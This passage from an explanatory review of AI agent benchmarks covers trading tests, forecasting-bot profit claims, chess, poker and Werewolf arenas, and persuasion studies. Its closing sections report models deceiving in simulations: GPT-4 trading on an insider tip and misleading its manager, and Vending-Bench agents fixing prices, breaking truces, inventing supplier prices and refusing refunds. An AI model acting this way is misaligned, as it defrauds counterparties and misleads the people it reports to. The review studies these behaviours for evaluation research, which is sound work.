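The models in rta-bench-1 were small or mid-sized. They all used the same general prompt, had no tools or long-term memory, and traded the most closely watched companies in the world. Wang's results therefore don't show what the strongest models could do with better research or in a neglected market.

Two other tests of trading agents reached similar results. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested models on trades around companies' earnings announcements. The models mostly just bought before an announcement, and Llama 3.2 3B did so at least 589 times out of 598. No model earned a statistically significant alpha against simple alternatives after correction for the number of tests. Four of 34 variants looked significant without the correction, but all four had seen the companies' real names, so they may have remembered the outcomes. A basic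 statistical model did at least as well as every agent. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents on options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Typical returns were negative in every task.

Newer models have been tested over a much shorter period. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a total of 200 accounts, each with $100,000 of imaginary money. Over seven trading days in October 2026, the accounts together gained 0.62%, while an S&P 500 fund gained 1.86%. Only 35 of the 200 accounts beat the fund.

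Accounts run by the same model often made the same bets, so the 200 accounts provide less evidence than 200 independent accounts would. All 50 that ran on Opus bought the chipmaker TSMC, including those that could not communicate with other accounts. Together, the 200 accounts lost $111,947 on semiconductor shares and made $122,403 on energy shares. A good week for chipmakers could have produced a very different result. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to the fund's return largely because it kept 82% of its money in that fund.

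The largest record of agents in actual use covers 3,505 accounts in which a Qwen model traded users' own money in joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*). Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, but each trade cost 2.3%, so few traders of any kind would have done well.

A second group of agents, trading mostly imaginary money from June 2026, had much lower costs. Over one week, 15% of its active accounts made money, compared with 53% of human accounts on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may over-represent successful traders. By late July the agents had lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. These agents mostly ran on a single mid-range model. When Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations,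 they found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

### Reports of large profits

Some builders of specialised forecasting bots report very different results. In July 2026, Scott Alexander repeated two of these reports, both of which he believes, in Astral Codex Ten. The founder of Preseen, whose bot has done well in forecasting tournaments, told him the bot had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

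A trader who makes only fair bets, and so profits only by luck, has at most a 1/M chance of ever multiplying the starting money by M. If the chance were higher, the trader could stop on reaching that amount and profit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance of doubling an account by luck can therefore be as high as one half, so the doublings midway through Alpha Arena are unremarkable. But the chance of turning $35 into $2 million by luck is at most about 1 in 57,000.

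Successful traders are much more likely to tell their story than unsuccessful ones, but even if 1,000 people with no skill had tried the same thing, the chance that any of them would succeed is below 2%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if Preseen's account is accurate. However, the account comes from a founder with a product to promote, and the result would mean much less if he had added money along the way or was describing the best of several trading accounts.

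Selection of winners is a much bigger problem for the FutureSearch report. A trader making fair bets can have up to an 80% chance of being 25% ahead at some point. If twenty start-ups were trading without skill, several could easily get that far ahead, and those would be the ones with a result to announce. Alexander acknowledges that the result could be luck, but adds that the company said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Independent results from several markets would be harder to explain by chance.

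Even a real profit may not come from unusually good judgement. Alexander points out that many people can beat prediction markets, but each opportunity may take them hours of work and let them bet only a few thousand dollars. A bot can bet on hundreds of markets every week. That is useful, but a bot could do it without forecasting any single event better than a good human forecaster.

This also makes Preseen's report compatible with Wang's results. Thousands of professionals study the 56 companies in rta-bench-1, whereas a small contract on Kalshi may have been mispriced because nobody had checked it.

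### Why good forecasts can lose money

A trader has to decide which markets to enter and how much to bet, and has to pay to trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates these decisions by applying five trading rules to one set of forecasts that the team's bot had made on Polymarket. This is a different team from the one behind rta-bench-1.

Betting $10 on every forecast that was higher than the price lost 10.7%. Betting the same total, but with more on the forecasts furthest above the price, lost 55.5%, because some of the most confident forecasts were badly wrong. The team's full system, which skipped doubtful bets and bet cautiously on the rest, gained 15.9%.

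The experiment shows that the trading rule can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence that this particular system works. It covers at most 58 trades, and Wang and colleagues had to value some of them at current prices because the events were still undecided. The forecasts were also poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Even the forecasts that the winning system kept scored 0.258. A trader can therefore make a profit over a few dozen bets with forecasts that are less accurate than a constant 50%.

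The standard formula for the size of a bet is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth of a trader's money when the probabilities are right:

share of money to bet = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and a model estimates that the event has a 60% chance. Under the Kelly formula, it should bet a third of its money. If it starts with $1,000, a win takes it to $1,500 and a loss to $667. Now suppose the true chance is 50%. The model is still right that the contract is underpriced, by 10 cents. But it will win only half of such bets, and a win followed by a loss takes it from $1,000 to $1,500 and back to $1,000, so its money doesn't grow in the long run. Many traders bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason. If the same model bet a quarter of that amount, its money would grow by about 1.5% per bet.

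Contest rules can also prevent a model from betting as much as it should. If a model correctly gives a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents, the best bet under the Kelly formula is 75% of its money, but Prediction Arena allowed no more than 15% on any one market.

Traders choosing between contracts have to consider when each one pays out as well as its price. A contract with an expected gain of 10% that pays out in ten days is usually better than one with an expected gain of 20% that pays out in a year, because the trader can reinvest the money sooner. Recognizing this would earn no extra credit in a forecasting tournament.

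Fees can easily exceed a forecaster's advantage. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) models Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. The gap between the buying and selling prices is often another 2 to 5 cents, according to Zhang and colleagues. A trader who buys at 50 cents, changes their mind and sells at 48 loses about 5.5 cents after two fees, or 11% of the purchase price. The models in Prediction Arena closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the event was decided, and most models lost money on average on these early exits.

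A cautious trader can finish ahead of a better one by trading less. Arora and Malpani had three programs trade in replays of four past Kalshi events. One that traded at random lost 0.13%, while an agent running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.77%. But the random program traded only 83 contracts and the agent traded 2,077, and the agent lost less per contract (5.3 cents, compared with 6.2). The third program, which followed a simple rule of buying after unusual price falls, gained 1.67%, almost all of it on one Bitcoin event.

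Better forecasts don't always bring better returns, even when the trading rule stays the same. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training a model to predict the market more accurately reduced its returns, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%. This can happen because accuracy counts every prediction equally, so a model can become more accurate by predicting more small price moves correctly and still lose money on a few large ones.

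Finally, a market may have too few contracts on sale at a good price for a large bet. There might be 200 contracts at 40 cents, another 200 at 44 cents, and the rest at 50 cents or more. A trader who believes the event has a 48% chance can expect to profit on 400 contracts but not on 4,000. Contests with imaginary money usually ignore this limit and fill every order. In Prediction Arena's live trading, the exchange frequently rejected the models' orders because nobody was offering contracts at the prices the models bid.

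Because of this limit, a large profit may also not predict another. Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether the bot could multiply its money by the same factor in another seven months. The founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people's bots were now competing for the rest. A better bot that started on Kalshi today might well earn less than his did.

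## What have games between models shown about strategic skill?

Luck is easier to average out in a game than in a market, because two players can repeat the same contest thousands of times on equal terms. Results so far show large differences between language models at chess and poker, and rapid improvement at chess. There is much less evidence that a model can study its opponent and change its play to win.

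### How Game Arena runs its games

Game Arena is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which Google owns. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues entered eleven models in chess and ten in poker, all available in February 2026. The models read the game state as text and reply with text.

In chess, the model sees the position in a standard one-line notation and a list of all the moves so far. The instructions are to reason step by step and play the strongest legal move, but they don't list the legal moves, so the model has to work out where each piece can go. If it proposes an illegal move, the program replies only that the move wasn't legal. The model then has three more attempts and loses the game if they all fail. The penalty in poker is milder. After two illegal actions in a row, the program checks for the model (stays in without betting) if that is free, and otherwise folds.

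Each pair of chess models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. A single game would be a poor guide to which model is stronger. Ignoring draws, a model that wins 60% of its games against a rival has a 40% chance of losing any one game, but only about a 7% chance of winning fewer than half of 40. For the same reason, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* distinguished the platform's first public chess tournament from its ranking. The tournament was a knockout exhibition, which OpenAI's o3 won, according to Chessdom. The ranking came from many games between every pair of models.

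### Chess results

Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1,325 (95% interval 1,217 to 1,428). Gemini 3 Flash Preview was second at 1,297, close enough that either could be the better player. o3 was third at 1,009, followed by GPT-5.2 at 933. The three Claude 4.5 models ranged from 236 for Opus to 122 for Haiku, and only DeepSeek V3.2 was lower, at zero. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 implies that Haiku would score about one point in 1,000 games against it.

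The weaker models began to lose track of the board in the middle game, which is also where the stronger models pulled ahead. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. A common error was leaving the king in check. A low rating can therefore reflect trouble with the rules as well as poor strategy.

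The number of retries allowed after an illegal move can greatly affect how often a model forfeits. If 20% of a model's proposed moves are illegal, and each retry is as likely to fail as the first attempt, the model would forfeit about 80% of 40-move games with one retry per move, but only 6% with three. Real errors cluster in difficult positions, so extra retries probably help less than this. *LLM Chess* (2025) recorded the legality of moves separately from their quality in games between more than 50 models and an opponent that moved at random, which makes it easier to see why a model is losing.

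### How duplicate poker reduces luck

The poker league uses two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack. Both players start every hand with 100 big blinds. In any one hand, the cards usually matter more than skill.

Game Arena reduces this luck by playing every deal twice with the seats swapped, a format known as duplicate poker. Suppose model A receives the better cards and wins 30 big blinds from model B. In the replay, B receives the better cards but wins only 22. A finishes 8 big blinds ahead, and the deal can't explain the difference because each model played both hands.

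Some luck remains because a model may fold in one version of a deal and stay in for the decisive card in the other. The two versions diverge further as the models react to earlier hands. Each pair therefore plays 10,000 deals twice, or 20,000 hands. The 45 pairs play 900,000 hands in total, and each model plays 180,000.

Even then, the average for the winner, GPT-5.2, has a margin of error of about 7 big blinds per 100 hands. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so it would be about 48 at 3,800 hands per model, the number Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give for an earlier contest called PokerBattle. A margin of 48 is too wide to distinguish GPT-5.2 from a player who breaks even.

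### Poker results

The table gives each model's winnings in big blinds per 100 hands and two of its betting habits.

| Model | Winnings | Raised when first to act | Folded to an opening raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 92% | 8% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 87% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 95% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 88% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 89% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 72% | 34% |
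| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 53% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% |

GPT-5 mini would have done better by folding every hand. The forced bet is half a big blind in one seat and a full big blind in the other, so a player who always folds loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 raised almost as often as GPT-5 mini and won the most, so aggression alone doesn't explain GPT-5 mini's losses. The difference probably comes from how the two models played once the shared cards appeared.

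In poker, one player's losses are another's winnings, so a very weak player can distort the rankings. The six profitable models won a combined 139 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini's losses equal 68% of that. This helps explain how Grok 4 finished third while winning only three pairings. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the league. o3 tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lost only to GPT-5.2, yet finished less than 3 big blinds ahead of Grok 4. Without GPT-5 mini in the league, Grok 4 might have ranked much lower.

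The other odd result is that GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. If a match is one 100-hand session, the pair played 200 of them, and 65% is more than four standard errors above an even split. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. (GPT-5 mini also won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash, but that could easily be chance.)

A difference in playing style is a more plausible explanation. Gemini 3 Pro often folded before any shared cards appeared, while GPT-5 mini raised almost every time it acted first. If Gemini played against GPT-5 mini as it did on average, its early folds could have lost it as many as 33 big blinds per 100 hands. Small, steady gains could win GPT-5 mini most matches, but it might still have lost money to Gemini overall, because the 65% figure measures matches won, not chips.

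### Do models adapt to their opponents?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues designed the poker league to give models a good chance to adapt. In each 100-hand session, a model gets the full history of earlier hands, including both players' private cards, whereas players in ordinary poker rarely see the cards an opponent folded. The instructions are to start from a game-theory-optimal strategy, one that no opponent can exploit, and to depart from it when the opponent shows a weakness. For example, a good player would fold less often against an opponent that raises 98% of the time, because many of those raises come from weak hands.

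The published figures on betting habits are averages over whole sessions and all opponents, so they don't show whether models learned about their opponents as they played. A model that did should do better in the last 20 hands of a session than in the first 20. Researchers could check this in the hand records, which the project has released.

The available results suggest that some models adapted poorly. GPT-5 mini had information showing that it was losing and which cards its opponents held, yet it did worse than a player who always folds. Gemini 3 Pro had the same information about GPT-5 mini and lost most of the matches between them.

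A player can do better against some opponents than others without adapting to any of them. For example, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors without learning anything. Mammadli and colleagues had ten small and mid-sized models play five games, with every pair meeting 300 times in each game. Each meeting was a single round, and the models were given no history, so they couldn't adapt. They still showed distinct styles, and one model almost always dared in Chicken.

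In Colonel Blotto, all ten models divided their troops almost evenly. Mammadli and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium, but a player who sends 11, 11 and 8 troops to three battlefields beats one who sends 10 to each, winning two of the three. An opponent who could see earlier rounds might notice this quickly.

Mammadli and colleagues also asked whether a program could learn which of the ten models to play against an unknown opponent. They scored each choice by averaging the model's payoff with a measure of how cheap it was to run, both on a scale from 0 to 100. In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, a program that knew the best choice against each opponent in advance scored 80.7, compared with 72.6 for the best single model. In the other four games, knowing the best choice raised the score by little more than a point or not at all. The comparison is rough because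 the opponents may not have been identical, but it suggests that the best choice of model depended strongly on the opponent in only one of the five games.

Programs that had to learn from results did worse. The most successful used Thompson sampling, which keeps an estimate of each model's score and the uncertainty around it. Before each round, it draws a random value from each model's range of plausible scores and selects the model with the highest draw. It therefore keeps trying models whose scores are uncertain and gradually stops selecting those that consistently score poorly. After 300 rounds, this program had averaged 47.7 in Cournot Duopoly, far below the best single model.

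A different program had Llama 3.3 70B read a log of past rounds and choose which model to send in. This program had the lowest score of the four learning programs in every game, partly because it was expensive to run. On payoff alone, it ranked last in Cournot Duopoly but first in Stag Hunt, a game that rewards cooperation.

Adapting faster isn't always better. When the opponent was also learning, ordinary Thompson sampling earned an average payoff of 47.1 in Cournot Duopoly. Two versions that gave less weight to old rounds or ignored them earned 27.5 and 33.2. Recent results are more relevant if the opponent has changed, but relying on them leaves less data, so the estimates are noisier.

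### Training for the game

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. Some teams trained their models on games, while others relied on instructions or added tools and memory. One ranking covered Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, in which a player gives one-word clues to help a teammate find hidden words. A second ranking covered Secret Mafia, a game of deception. Teams practised on an open ladder, then submitted final versions to a separate contest with new ratings.

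In2AI won the three-game ranking with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The team had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned rewards. The same model also won the division with no size limit, narrowly beating second place by 38.0 to 37.1. That division included the much larger GPT-5, which had instructions but no special training. In Colonel Blotto, another team used language models to teach a network more than 1,000 times smaller than Qwen3-8B, and it won 78.4% of its games. Training for a particular game can evidently make up for a large gap in general ability.

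Adding memory without training sometimes made agents worse. When one team gave its agent a component for remembering events and drawing conclusions from them, its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. Training the same design on examples from a stronger model raised the win rate to 45%. This is another reason not to assume that a model with a full history of its opponent's play will use that history well.

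Rule-breaking affected these rankings even more visibly than in chess. In the final stage, illegal clues ended 38.6% of Codenames games, usually by directly revealing a hidden word. An agent could therefore rise in the ranking just by giving legal clues when its opponents did not. Invalid moves ended 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games. The prisoner's dilemma games had no recorded errors, probably because the choices were simple and the program replaced invalid replies with a default.

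The final stage of the three-game *MINDGAMES* ranking required only 30 games of each type from every agent. Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 runs per pairing before the number of detectable differences between models levelled off. The two contests used different games and methods, but small gaps in the *MINDGAMES* ratings still deserve little confidence.

### Newer models and specialised programs

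Chess results for newer models come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a live leaderboard. It uses engines of known strength to rate models on roughly the same scale as human players on the website Lichess. These are some of its entries in early December 2026, with each model's reasoning effort in brackets.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 13 |
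| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 1,963 | 1,813 to 2,112 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1,867 | 1,637 to 2,098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1,643 | 1,545 to 1,741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1,072 | 882 to 1,261 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 1,010 | 657 to 1,364 | 17 |

OpenAI's rating rose by 924 points in the nine months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rose by a similar amount between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, although both Claude ratings are based on few games. Google runs Game Arena, but Gemini models also lead on this separate site and did poorly in Game Arena's poker games, both of which are evidence against favouritism.

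This progress has made some recent findings outdated. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games and found that none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur. The leaderboard now rates GPT-6 Astra 368 points above Maia-1100.

A chess rating is still a poor measure of a model's general quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does not reason before it answers, is rated well above GPT-5.2, possibly because it learned from many written records of chess games. Ratings also depend on settings, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 1,963 at high effort to 623 at medium effort. This leaderboard allows only one retry after an illegal move, so models that often make illegal moves will do worse here than in Game Arena.

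Specialised programs remain stronger. The highest rating on the site, 2,357, belongs to the chess engine eubos, which has won 63 games and drawn one. The interval for Gemini 4 Carbon extends above that rating, but eubos is far from the best engine. Kelly (2026) points out in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Stockfish can beat any human player and examines millions of positions per second. Kelly argues that language models play more like people, using pattern recognition to narrow the search. The evidence is that the models discuss ideas such as pawn structure and king safety in their written reasoning. This is suggestive, but a model can write a sensible explanation for a move it chose in some other way.

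In poker, the comparison is less direct because Game Arena's league included no specialised program. Libratus, one such program, beat professionals in 2017 by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 won by a larger margin, but against much weaker opponents, one of which lost more than it would have by folding every hand.

The language models could not use tools in any of these comparisons. A model with access to a computer could run Stockfish, so a model's strength without tools matters mainly as a test of reasoning.

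### What a game adds to a fixed test

Much of what a chess league measures can be tested without an opponent. In principle, the best move depends only on the position, so a tester can show a model a position and compare its answer with an engine's. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) does this with 100 positions that have appeared nowhere else. A program plays six random moves for each side, lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, and picks out positions where the player missed the only good move, discarding the most obvious captures. No leading model reached 40% when the test came out in December 2025, while the two best of five human players each solved 75% of a sample of 20.

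These puzzles are cheap to run, and Epoch AI can generate harder ones as models improve. Every model faces the same positions, so the results don't depend on which other models are competing. A test like this would probably have shown much of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A full game reveals small differences in reliability better than separate puzzles do. Suppose one model avoids a serious mistake on 98% of its moves and another on 99%. A test of 100 positions can't reliably distinguish them, but over 40 moves, the weaker model has a 45% chance of making no serious mistakes and the stronger one has a 67% chance. A chess win is therefore some evidence that a model can keep up its standard for a whole game, which separate puzzles don't test.

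In poker, a fixed test can also catch many errors. PokerBench contains 11,000 situations with calculated solutions, and a test of that kind should expose Gemini 3 Pro's habit of folding too much. But the most profitable action can depend on the opponent, and then no single answer is right against everyone. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and the opponent bets another 100. Calling costs 100 chips and wins 200 if the opponent is bluffing. Against someone who bluffs half the time, a call earns 50 chips on average. Against someone who bluffs a tenth of the time, it loses 70.

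An arena can test whether a model adapts to its opponents, which a fixed set of hands can't. But a win doesn't show that the model adapted, since its usual style may have suited the opponent. A direct test would have the same model play the same opponents with and without the history of earlier hands. The difference in its winnings would show how much it gains from studying its opponents.

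## What can an arena reveal about deception and manipulation?

Deception depends on the opponent even more than poker does, because a lie works only if somebody believes it. Suppose a tester asks a model to write an email claiming that it has sent an overdue payment. A grader can judge whether the email sounds plausible. But a supplier waiting for the money might check the bank account, ask for a receipt or notice that last week's excuse was different. The model would then have to keep up the lie. A fixed test can't measure how well it would do that, because nobody in the test is trying to catch the model lying.

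This is a good argument about capability but a much weaker one about propensity. Only a responsive opponent can show how often a model's lies succeed against someone who may see through them. But a tester can often learn whether a model lies unprompted without one, by scripting a situation in which lying would help and honesty is also possible, then reading what the model writes.

Werewolf can't measure propensity at all, because its rules require the werewolves to lie.

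### Werewolf

Each game of Werewolf in Game Arena has eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other. The other six, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers, form the village team and know only their own roles. Every night the Doctor chooses a player to protect, the Seer learns one player's role and the werewolves choose a victim. Every day the survivors speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and vote on whom to exile. The village team wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as village team members left.

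The models write private reasoning with each action, so researchers can compare what a model playing a werewolf told the other players with what it wrote privately.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the usual rules of Werewolf because lying was too hard under them. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles, the village won 73.4% of 500 games. The Seer could announce itself at once and the Doctor could protect it every night, so the werewolves couldn't kill the one player who could expose them. The researchers stopped the Doctor from protecting itself, or from protecting the same player two nights running. They also rotated the order of speaking and voting, and changed tied votes so that nobody was eliminated. With these changes, the village won 56.7% of games.

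For comparison, a village with no Seer or Doctor that exiled a random player every day would win about 23% of games. The village therefore got a lot of useful information from the discussion and the Seer, even though the werewolves ran on the same model. But a contest between copies of one model can't show whether that model is good at both lying and detecting lies or bad at both.

In the full league of eight models, each rating is the percentage a player would gain or lose by switching to that model. Gemini 3 Pro was first at +0.10%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at −0.36%, GPT-5.2 at −1.12% and Claude Opus 4.5 at −1.31%. GPT-5 mini was last at −6.78%.

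Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also split each rating by role. The two Gemini models did well both as werewolves and on the village team, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were weak more specifically as the Seer. The Seer knows something true that the other villagers can't check, and a werewolf can claim to be the Seer too. Speaking early makes the Seer the werewolves' next target, but a Seer that waits may seem to be making up a story to save itself. A low Seer rating suggests that a model has trouble being believed when it tells the truth, so a single overall rating would be a misleading measure of deception.

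Even the werewolf part of the rating reflects more than skill at lying. If the werewolves and the Doctor choose at random on the first night, the werewolves kill the Seer in one game out of seven. This luck evens out over thousands of games, but differences in playing style still affect the rating. A werewolf might win by saying little while the villagers accuse one another. The published game records contain every message and vote, so researchers could measure deception more directly by counting how often a werewolf's false claim was followed by votes against an innocent player.

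### Agent Island

Players in Murphy's seven-player *Agent Island* don't have to lie, but they have many opportunities to do so in private conversations and public pitches. Betraying an ally can help a player survive a round, but the ally may later help choose the winner.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was far ahead of the other 48 models. Its estimated skill was 5.64, compared with 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for GPT-5.3-Codex. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while a player with no advantage would win one in seven.

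Favouritism explains only part of this, because OpenAI finalists also won about 61% of the votes from other companies' models. Models favoured finalists from their own maker by 8.3 points overall. The preference was strongest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points, and too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic finalists, at 3.7. The players had anonymous labels, so models may have preferred arguments written in a style like their own.

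A high skill number doesn't show how a model won. In one game that Murphy published, two players had agreed not to vote for each other, and both told the group that anyone who dwelt on alliances was a "red flag". A third player pointed out that their wording was nearly identical and argued that they were coordinating, which one of the pair had already said in its pitch. Three of the five remaining players, including the pair, voted the accuser out, and one of them called the complaint "paranoia framing". The pair met in the final. The winner's closing pitch stressed its openness, including the times it had told players directly that it had voted against them.

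The pair protected their own alliance by persuading the group to distrust anyone who complained about alliances. They didn't need to say anything false. Some readers will call that manipulation and others ordinary politics. The question can't be settled from the game's result, so researchers who want to study manipulation here have to read the conversations. Murphy warns that the same records could help someone train models to be more persuasive.

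### Persuading people

Models may be easier or harder to fool than people are, so a good record in either game is weak evidence about the danger to human users. Contests with a human audience are more relevant. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially good evidence because donors did more than politely agree.

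Persuading someone doesn't require deceiving them. A canvasser can raise money by saying true things about a good charity, and an AI system might do better because it is patient or knows more relevant facts. To use a persuasion contest to test for deception, researchers would also have to check whether the successful arguments were true and, when they weren't, whether the system had reason to know it.

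### Lies that nobody asked for

The best-known early test of a model's propensity to deceive had no opponents. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a company under pressure to improve its results. The model received a tip about a coming merger and was told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade, though nobody had instructed it to do either. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current models.

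A simulated business gives a model many more chances to be dishonest. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance, whether or not it earned the money honestly, and its instructions are to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

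In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the models can email one another, trade goods and send money. Their human names conceal which model each rival is, but not the fact that it is an AI system.

An Arena contest in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes how Sol proposed that all three sell drinks for at least $2.15 a bottle, when they were paying $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

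The incentive to break the agreement is large. If customers always choose the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal, then for every three bottles they buy, Sol would earn 65 cents by keeping the agreement and $1.92 by breaking it. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A model running a machine alone could not have shown this behaviour, because it would have had no rivals to betray.

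Claude models have also behaved badly towards rivals. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied having done so several simulated months later. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored requests for refunds.

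### How the company at the table matters

In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 4.8 would probably not have fixed prices in these runs if Fable 5 had not been playing. A misconduct score, like a skill rating, therefore depends on who else is competing.

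Five runs is also a very small sample. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to coordinate. But Andon Labs found that the share of emails in which it tried to do so was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

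Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, joined none in four. Four games against different rivals would be weak evidence on their own, but Opus 5.5 also considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain its record.

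### Does lying pay?

A model can misremember a price, so a false statement isn't always a lie. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. This sensible but strict definition leaves out misleading statements that are literally true, and it may be hard to apply to promises the model never meant to keep.

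Several lies to suppliers meet this standard. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price, which was 26% below the real one. In another run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

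Models told these lies while operating their machines alone, so researchers don't need an arena to observe dishonesty. A simulated supplier that answers emails is enough, and comparisons are easier because every model can face the same kind of supplier. Adding rivals lets researchers also observe broken agreements and lies to competitors.

The table gives average balances from the runs without rivals and the conduct that Andon Labs reported, including conduct in the Arena.

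| Model | Balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
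| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |

The most profitable model never lied, so a high score is not evidence of deceit. Deceit doesn't reliably lead to a high score either, since Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in its five Arena runs and still finished behind both rivals. But we can't tell from the table how much lying affects profit, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-6 Sol might have made less money without its lies, and Opus 5.5 might have done even worse. A better experiment would run the same model many times with and without an instruction to be honest, then compare the profits.

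That experiment would also help address a common objection to arenas, that a winner may not have deceived anyone. Scoring each role separately helps in Werewolf, but in open-ended contests researchers have to count deceptive acts separately from wins, as Andon Labs does.

### Is it only role-play?

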